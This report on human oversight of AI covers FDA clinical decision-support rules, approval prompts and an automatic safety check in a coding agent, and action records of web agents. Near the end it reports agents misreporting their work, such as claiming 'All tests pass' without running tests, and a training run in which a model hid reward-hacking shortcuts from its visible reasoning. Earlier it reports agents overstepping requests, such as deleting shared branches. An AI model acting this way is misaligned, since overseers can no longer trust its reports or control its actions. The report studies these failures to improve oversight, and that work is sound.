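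The AI systems for mammograms and colonoscopies fail the first condition for the exemption, so they are devices whether or not doctors can check them. Ordinary drug-interaction alerts can qualify, and the FDA lists them among its examples.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The text, which appears in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways. But it recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

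- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it and standards for its quality
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected data

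The first three items mostly help a doctor decide how far to trust the software in general. Only the last helps much in catching a particular mistake, such as a recommendation based on an old test result. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

The guidance defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". It lists the two errors that Skitka measured, omission and commission, and adds that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. The FDA therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, however much information it shows. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts as a medical device even if it lists every measurement behind the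 warning.

The law firm Cooley describes the revisions as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another law firm, Covington, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 version dealt with urgency under the third condition, so moving it to the fourth changes the reasoning more than the result. Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

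Two of the FDA's examples show how the test works when time isn't short. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guideline behind the list, explains how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected data was missing. Another program uses the radiologist's written report to suggest what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but it fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or which factors most influenced the suggestion. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device.

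This is a reasonable standard for what software should show, but it covers only whether professionals can check a recommendation, not whether they do. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues had enough information to catch many of the errors in their drafts, but they sent a large share of those drafts unedited. A developer could plant errors to test whether professionals catch them, but the guidance says only that some developers may need to do usability testing.

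It is also unclear how the test applies to chatbots. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes grading risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). But it doesn't settle which uses of generative AI count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA took comments until 19 October and has described the paper as a basis for discussion, not a draft of new rules.

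According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, organisations that represent doctors and hospitals used the consultation to ask the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These organisations clearly have an interest in placing responsibility elsewhere, but the trials give their argument some support. A developer can collect the thousands of cases needed to find out how often the software is wrong, and for which patients, whereas a single doctor can only compare each recommendation with that patient's record.

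## Approval prompts in a coding agent

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one action before an AI agent takes it. The person is judging the software's decision, whereas a drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already made their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is a useful case because Anthropic has published figures on how people answer its prompts and has compared their answers with those of an automatic check. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most prompts with this check by default.

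### What the user sees

Claude Code reads and edits files on the user's computer and runs commands in the shell, the text interface through which programmers start other programs. In its manual mode, it runs many harmless commands without asking, such as listing the files in a folder, and stops before most commands that could change something. The documentation from Anthropic includes a typical prompt. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell) there is a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four options:

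- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with `npm test`
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place
- no

Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce future prompts. "Don't ask again" covers all later sessions in the same project. Refusing can take more effort than approving. A refusal without a comment stops the work until the user gives a new instruction. If the user adds a comment, Claude treats it as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

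To judge the command properly, the user needs to know:

- what code it will run
- what that code can reach, such as a live database or only a test copy
- whether the effects can be undone
- whether it is part of what the user asked for

Users can't answer most of these questions from the prompt alone. `npm test` runs whatever the project has listed as its tests, which Claude may have edited a minute earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in `setup.py` to run. Of the 290 problem reports the paper examines, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

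Sometimes the command is clear, but it is uncertain what the user wanted. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant just the copies on their own machine, which only the user could confirm.

The description above the command is also a weak basis for a decision, because the agent supplies it. Anthropic removes such descriptions from the input to its automatic check so that Claude can't use them to lead it to a bad decision, but human reviewers still see them.

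Claude Code's prompts are fairly typical. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial agents show a single line of raw command text, which technical users can judge but other people usually can't. Some agents ask only "Allow this action?" without describing the action.

A better prompt might show what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then reports the observed effects to an automatic approver. If the approver refuses, the system discards the changes. In a test where harmful behaviour was hidden inside the tools that commands called, the system let harm through 7.8% of the time, while each of six existing systems let it through at least 35.3% of the time. The new system blocked only 1.0% of matching safe tasks.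 Such reports might also help people make better decisions, but the approver in these tests was software, and a person would still have to read the report.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its first account of the automatic check, that users accepted 93% of prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

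The share of refusals had therefore fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become more careless, or Claude may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of prompts and users had probably changed too. People who are tired of prompts often exempt routine commands or turn the prompts off, so the remaining prompts should cover riskier requests and go to more careful reviewers. That would raise the share of refusals, so it can't easily explain the fall.

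Users who review prompts carefully could still approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting a task, compared with 3% of single actions.

This difference doesn't show that people read plans 13 times as carefully, because someone can also reject a plan when they prefer a different design, have thought of another requirement or want more detail. The reject option, "No, keep planning", prompts the user to tell Claude what to change. People rarely have such reasons to refuse a command like `npm test`. Still, they probably do engage more with plans, which are written in ordinary language and cover decisions that users have opinions about.

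People's settings are better evidence that they don't want to review every action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written their own rules to allow some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Some of these users will have been working in an isolated environment where Claude could do little damage, the only situation where Anthropic recommends switching off the prompts.

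Independent research supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. Developers who carefully reviewed the finished code were about as likely to give these answers as those who didn't.

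Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how freely they approve actions. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there was no sign that developers who knew of problems or worked on high-stakes systems were more careful.

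### The trial of 1,053 testers

To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, one approval prompt's text was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

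The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people refused only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
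| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the check together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone (89.0%). If each session had about 50 prompts, people would have answered more than 50,000 prompts to stop those six additional commands.

People were also less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the check missed. They refused 14.6% of those it blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. The dangerous commands that the check missed apparently tended to look harmless to people as well.

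The results also fit the idea of approval fatigue. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

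Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, though. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, perhaps because they didn't read them, didn't understand them or didn't care what happened. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would therefore not be enough to produce good review.

They had little reason to care, because a dangerous command couldn't destroy their work or leak their employer's data, and reading each prompt would have slowed them down. By the cost-of-checking rule, approving everything was close to the sensible choice. Someone at risk of losing a week's work would presumably look harder, so the 13.6% probably underestimates how well developers protect their own projects. The size of the underestimate is hard to know, because survey respondents with more at stake didn't report taking more care.

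The trial also counts only the dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't report what share of the harmless ones the check would have blocked. However, it reported earlier that a previous version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones by its own employees, so the high score is unlikely to have come from indiscriminate blocking.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic designed the check, paid for the trial and sells a product that is more attractive when it can work for hours without stopping. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a team with no stake in the result should repeat the trial.

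*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some people approved actions one at a time, some relied on review by a model, and others wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, so they are not an easy replacement for approval prompts. People's approvals were a poor safeguard in this study too, since a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

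### Mistakes the check makes

The commands in the trial were clearly dangerous, but Claude's real mistakes are often less obvious, because they tend to be reasonable steps towards the user's goal that go further than the user wanted. In its first account of the check, Anthropic reported testing it on 52 real examples from its employees' sessions. The check missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

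These 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person noticed the danger in at least some of them. People in the trial added almost nothing to the check, but these cases show that attentive people working on their own projects do sometimes stop real mistakes. The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the collection doesn't include actions that nobody noticed.

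In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change and Claude tries to overwrite the project's shared history, the check could treat the request as consent for the overwrite. Users know what they meant, so they may be better than software at catching this mistake, even if they are worse at recognising a destructive command.

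Anthropic could have made the check stricter by using just its fast first stage, which on its own missed only 6.6% of the actions it should have stopped. But that stage also stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic added a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one stops. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses.

Even if the check blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks could be mistakes. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check would block about 0.8 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones per 1,000, so about five blocks in six would be wrong. Doctors would soon ignore a warning that was wrong this often, but a false block here usually doesn't interrupt the user, because Claude gets the refusal and tries another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

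In its first account, Anthropic said the check was a large improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and in August it reported that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. It still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", although terminal sessions on every plan now start in it by default.

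This advice is sensible but hard to follow. The trial suggests that reviewers who approve dozens of routine actions become worse at noticing a dangerous one. A developer who turns off auto mode only for production changes will see fewer prompts and have a clear reason to read them. Whether that is enough to restore careful review is still unknown, but testing it would be more useful than testing whether people can stay alert all day.

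### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

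This evidence is closer than the trial to what users care about, because the projects and the damage were real. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

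Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand, so people who followed the advice would have done more of their production work in manual mode, and mistakes in production work are more likely to score 7. On the other hand, Claude may take more actions in an auto session, which gives it more chances to do harm. Some harmful actions in "manual" sessions may also never have produced a prompt, because many users had written broad exemptions.

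The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode caused less harm. But it shows that serious, unrequested damage happens in sessions where people are supposed to approve actions, and it is consistent with the trial. Together, the comparison and the trial are fairly good evidence that the automatic check is safer than the way people ordinarily use prompts. Neither tests the check against a developer who reads each command and knows what it does.

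### Choosing when to interrupt

People have to check an agent's progress at some point, even if software reviews its individual actions. Checking after every step is tedious, but if people check only at the end, an early mistake can ruin all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* calculates the best times to check during the task.

Its researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a final result was wrong, people usually went back to the start, looked through the steps for the first error and told the agent how to fix it. Then they waited while it redid the work from there. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. Each step has some chance of going right, and one wrong step spoils all later ones. If every step is 90% reliable, the chance that the first error comes at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of finishing ten steps without an error is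 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For any proposed next check, the expected time is

time to confirm + the sum, over every step since the last check, of (chance that the first error is there × time to find it, correct it and redo the work)

plus the expected time for the rest of the task. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total. In one example, the five steps of a task are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% reliable, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step always takes the same time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are closest together where errors are most likely.

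The time saved by checking an agent's work partway through a task depends heavily on where the error occurs. In a ten-step task where each step takes 20 seconds, if step 2 goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. A check after step 5 would cut this to four and save 100 seconds. If the error is in step 9, the check after step 5 saves no repeated work.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks at the calculated points cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle and 4.5% more when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. Each check was also quicker because there were fewer steps to review.

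The conditions favoured checking because six of each person's seven tasks contained an error and the researchers had fixed the agent's reliability at 87.5% to 93% per step. With an agent that rarely fails, the same checks would take time and save little. The formula would then schedule fewer of them, but only if the developer had good estimates of the agent's reliability on the user's own tasks.

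The formula also counts only time, so a misplaced item in a shopping basket and an email to the wrong person differ only in how long the work takes to redo. A progress check can limit the damage from mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work, but the agent has to ask before it takes an action that nobody can undo.

### Predicting what people would allow

Agents also need permission to use personal data, and software might learn to grant it on the user's behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues had about 200 people train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that some of the data might be unnecessary.

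People shared too much far more often than too little. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time. They were more cautious about data that sounded sensitive, sometimes too cautious. They withheld social security numbers in 46.3% of cases, including for tasks that required them, but unnecessarily shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of cases. They seem to have considered whether the data was private more than whether the task needed it.

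The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's choices from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, but these were only about a quarter of the total, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

These figures are less impressive given that 69% of the decisions in the data used for the predictions were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right that often. Without any record of a person's past choices, the model scored slightly worse, at 66.9%. With a few past answers, it scored 77.7%. Even with the full record, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

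Another problem is that the model learns to predict what people chose, and people often chose badly. Even a perfect predictor would share unnecessary data just as they did, without giving them a chance to reconsider. It would also learn to approve requests that tired users had accepted out of habit. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests, warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may come from fatigue.

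### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code have found their own alternative to approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the point where Claude stops.)

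Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude but have changed how they do it, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, where it interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

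Some of the increase probably comes from people interrupting actions they would have refused at the prompt in manual mode. With the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop an action. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more active supervisors from the start.

People's reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that they do it mostly to steer it. The most common reason (32%) was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, and the next (17%) was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Steering is valuable, and it is hard to do through a prompt about a single command. But interrupting works only if somebody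 is watching at the right moment, and a command can delete a database before anyone has read it.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. The user can answer such questions better than any check can, because they are about what the user wants. In the survey, 57% of developers also wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

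Irreversible actions may be rare enough that people could give each approval prompt proper attention if an agent asked only before those actions. In nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so such an agent would ask about once every 125 actions. Claude classified the actions, often without knowing what happened afterwards, so the true share could be quite different. The agent would also depend on software to recognise which actions can't be undone, and the user would never be asked about the ones the software missed.

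## Action records of a web-browsing agent

With approval prompts, people check single actions while an agent works. Many people would rather leave the agent alone and check the result afterwards. For that they need an action record, the list of steps, reasons, screenshots and sources that the agent shows for its work. Unlike a prompt, a record doesn't single out one action to check, so the reader has to work out where a mistake might be.

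Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, has one of the few action records that researchers have tested on people. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Magentic-UI*, and one of the tasks they gave it shows what people can and can't learn from a record. A parent asks how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits a year.

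### From plan to final answer

Magentic-UI first writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept. It then carries out the plan in a browser that the user can watch or take over. A text panel beside the browser describes each action, with an icon that opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the interface collapses that step's actions to keep the panel from filling up. The user can check the final answer by reopening the steps or asking follow-up questions.

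| Stage | What the user sees | What it could reveal about the aquarium answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A short list of steps | Where the agent intends to look for prices |
| Work in progress | The live browser, a description of each action, screenshots | Whether the agent found a price for each person |
| Finished step | A summary, with the actions folded away | That the agent has finished looking up prices |
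| Final answer | The saving, with a short account of the work | Whether the total looks plausible |

The second stage has the most useful evidence, but people who leave the agent to work unattended will miss it and can see it later only by unfolding the steps.

The agent can also interrupt the user to ask for approval before actions it classes as irreversible, which don't include looking up a price. It can ask questions too, but its designers instructed it to ask as few as possible. It therefore makes many small choices by itself.

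Two of those choices caused trouble in the aquarium task. The agent often couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. The family makes four visits, so a $5 error in that estimate becomes a $20 error in the saving. The aquarium also has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere.

### What users missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this record. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants had the agent do the aquarium task, order a pizza and collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

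| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI had flagged it for one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The count of ten wrong answers is lenient, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

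The residency assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but consistently assumed that they didn't at the aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency. The agent apparently took whichever route needed less work, and the family couldn't tell this from the final figure.

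Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but some choices belong to the user. For example, aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. No model could have inferred these preferences from the request.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. This catches absurd answers efficiently, but it can miss an estimated ticket price because the total is still believable. Even people who saw a problem didn't always pursue it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

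The participants were new to the interface and were handling three tasks at once, so the study can't show how often people miss errors in ordinary use. But many of them wanted to use such an agent while multitasking, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

### Summaries that hide the faulty step

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter versions:

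- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- A cited summary gave the answer and a brief justification, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- A list of requirements and assumptions set out what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each condition the agent had met. Below this came choices the agent had made that could change the answer, such as assuming that a family wouldn't bring guests.

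Participants saw tasks that the agent had already finished and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Each version came with three tasks, two of which had wrong answers. The full record was always available.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
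| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so they don't establish a clear ranking. Each version also had its own tasks, so the mistakes that people judged with the list may have been easier to spot. People spent longer with the list and went back to the full record more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary). This extra reading could explain some of the list's advantage.

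Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The aquarium task shows why a reasonable-looking process is a poor test of the answer. A flowchart of the task might list these steps: open the website, find the prices, multiply by four, and subtract the result from the cost of the passes. A careful reader could catch the mistake in the last step, which should subtract the cost of the passes from the cost of the tickets. But even with that step corrected, the flowchart would look the same whether the agent had read the youth price or made it up.

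A summary of the process can therefore reveal a step that is missing or wrong in principle, but it doesn't show when the agent carried out a sound step badly. One participant, whose task was to find hikes recommended by people with children, caught an error by noticing that the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. Summaries save the reader time by leaving out detail, and mistakes like the invented price are in that detail.

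A list of requirements is organised around what the answer needs, so a missing price can appear as an unmet requirement. One participant ranked this version first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other versions conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". Other participants found it confusing because it separated the evidence from the order of events.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

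For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption opened the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary record and four with the new design. Half the answers were wrong.

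| | Ordinary record | New design | Effect size, *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

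People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new design, compared with 35 with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the new design didn't help them catch more errors in this sample. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers, which people had rejected with the ordinary record.

The design may still be useful, because the interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Reliably detecting a real difference of four percentage points would take roughly 1,700 judgements per design, even if every judgement were independent. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the designs. The time saving is plausible but unproven, since its interval includes zero.

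Only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. This result is based on 11 missed errors with each design, and the calculation treats the two sets as coming from separate groups of people, although the same people used both designs. The researchers calculated nine intervals in all. If these were independent and the design had no effect, the chance of at least one excluding zero would be more than one in three.

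Still, the pattern is worth testing in a larger study. With the ordinary record, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so they could use their doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the new design, they were about equally sure of both. A display with this effect would make people worse at deciding what to recheck, even if their accuracy stayed the same.

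The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers made the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The ticks looked like the results of a check, but they showed only what the agent had reported. Software that produced such lists automatically could repeat the agent's mistakes and add new ones.

### Searches the agent never made

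In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the appetiser section, although the heading was visible. In the third study, one of the agent's wrong answers was that no film starring Isabelle Adjani met the user's conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. A record of such a search can be accurate in every detail without showing what the agent missed. To notice the omission, readers have to know roughly what a complete search would include, or do part of it themselves.

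Each of the 12 participants in the third study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. A list of assumptions helps a little because it names alternatives, such as resident prices, but it can only include alternatives its writer thought of. Two participants also worried that a very short list meant something was missing.

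Another approach makes it easier for people to try the missing search. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 records of web tasks and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average record contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages, reopens them as live web pages with the agent's filters and searches restored, and highlights the evidence.

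In one example, the agent searched for student flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A HANSEL user can see the wrong city, correct it on the same page and get new results without setting the other filters again. Someone checking the aquarium answer could presumably tick the residency box in the same way.

Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four others with an ordinary interface that had source links. Both interfaces also showed the full record. Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When they got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

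HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so it missed about one in seven. It is also designed to leave out abandoned attempts. This shortens the record, but it can hide the fact that the agent looked for something and failed to find it. Several participants in the studies of Magentic-UI wanted to see such failed searches.

The time an agent takes may also help users spot wrong answers. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's median run lasted 114 seconds when it got the answer right and 237 seconds when it got it wrong. An interface could flag unusually long runs. Users could read the flag in a second, but it wouldn't identify the mistake, and some runs are long because the task is hard.

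### Whether the record is true

So far, the problem has been finding a mistake in a basically accurate record, but in the pizza task the record itself was wrong. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A flowchart or checklist based on that log would have repeated the error, however well designed, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

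Coding agents also write inaccurate accounts of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions with action logs recorded automatically by the software running the agents. The reports mentioned about 1 action in 11. This isn't alarming in itself, since a typical session had 59 actions and few people want to read about every file the agent opened.

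More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done. The measure is rough, because it sorts everything into six broad types of action and a typical report made only four claims. But some cases are clear. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a proposed code change when it had only inspected existing work.

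The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew these from claims that simple matching couldn't settle, so the share of unsupported claims across all reports is probably lower. They suggest that interfaces mark any claimed result that no logged action could have verified. Such a mark would be more useful than a green tick based on the agent's own account.

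Many records also display the agent's reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

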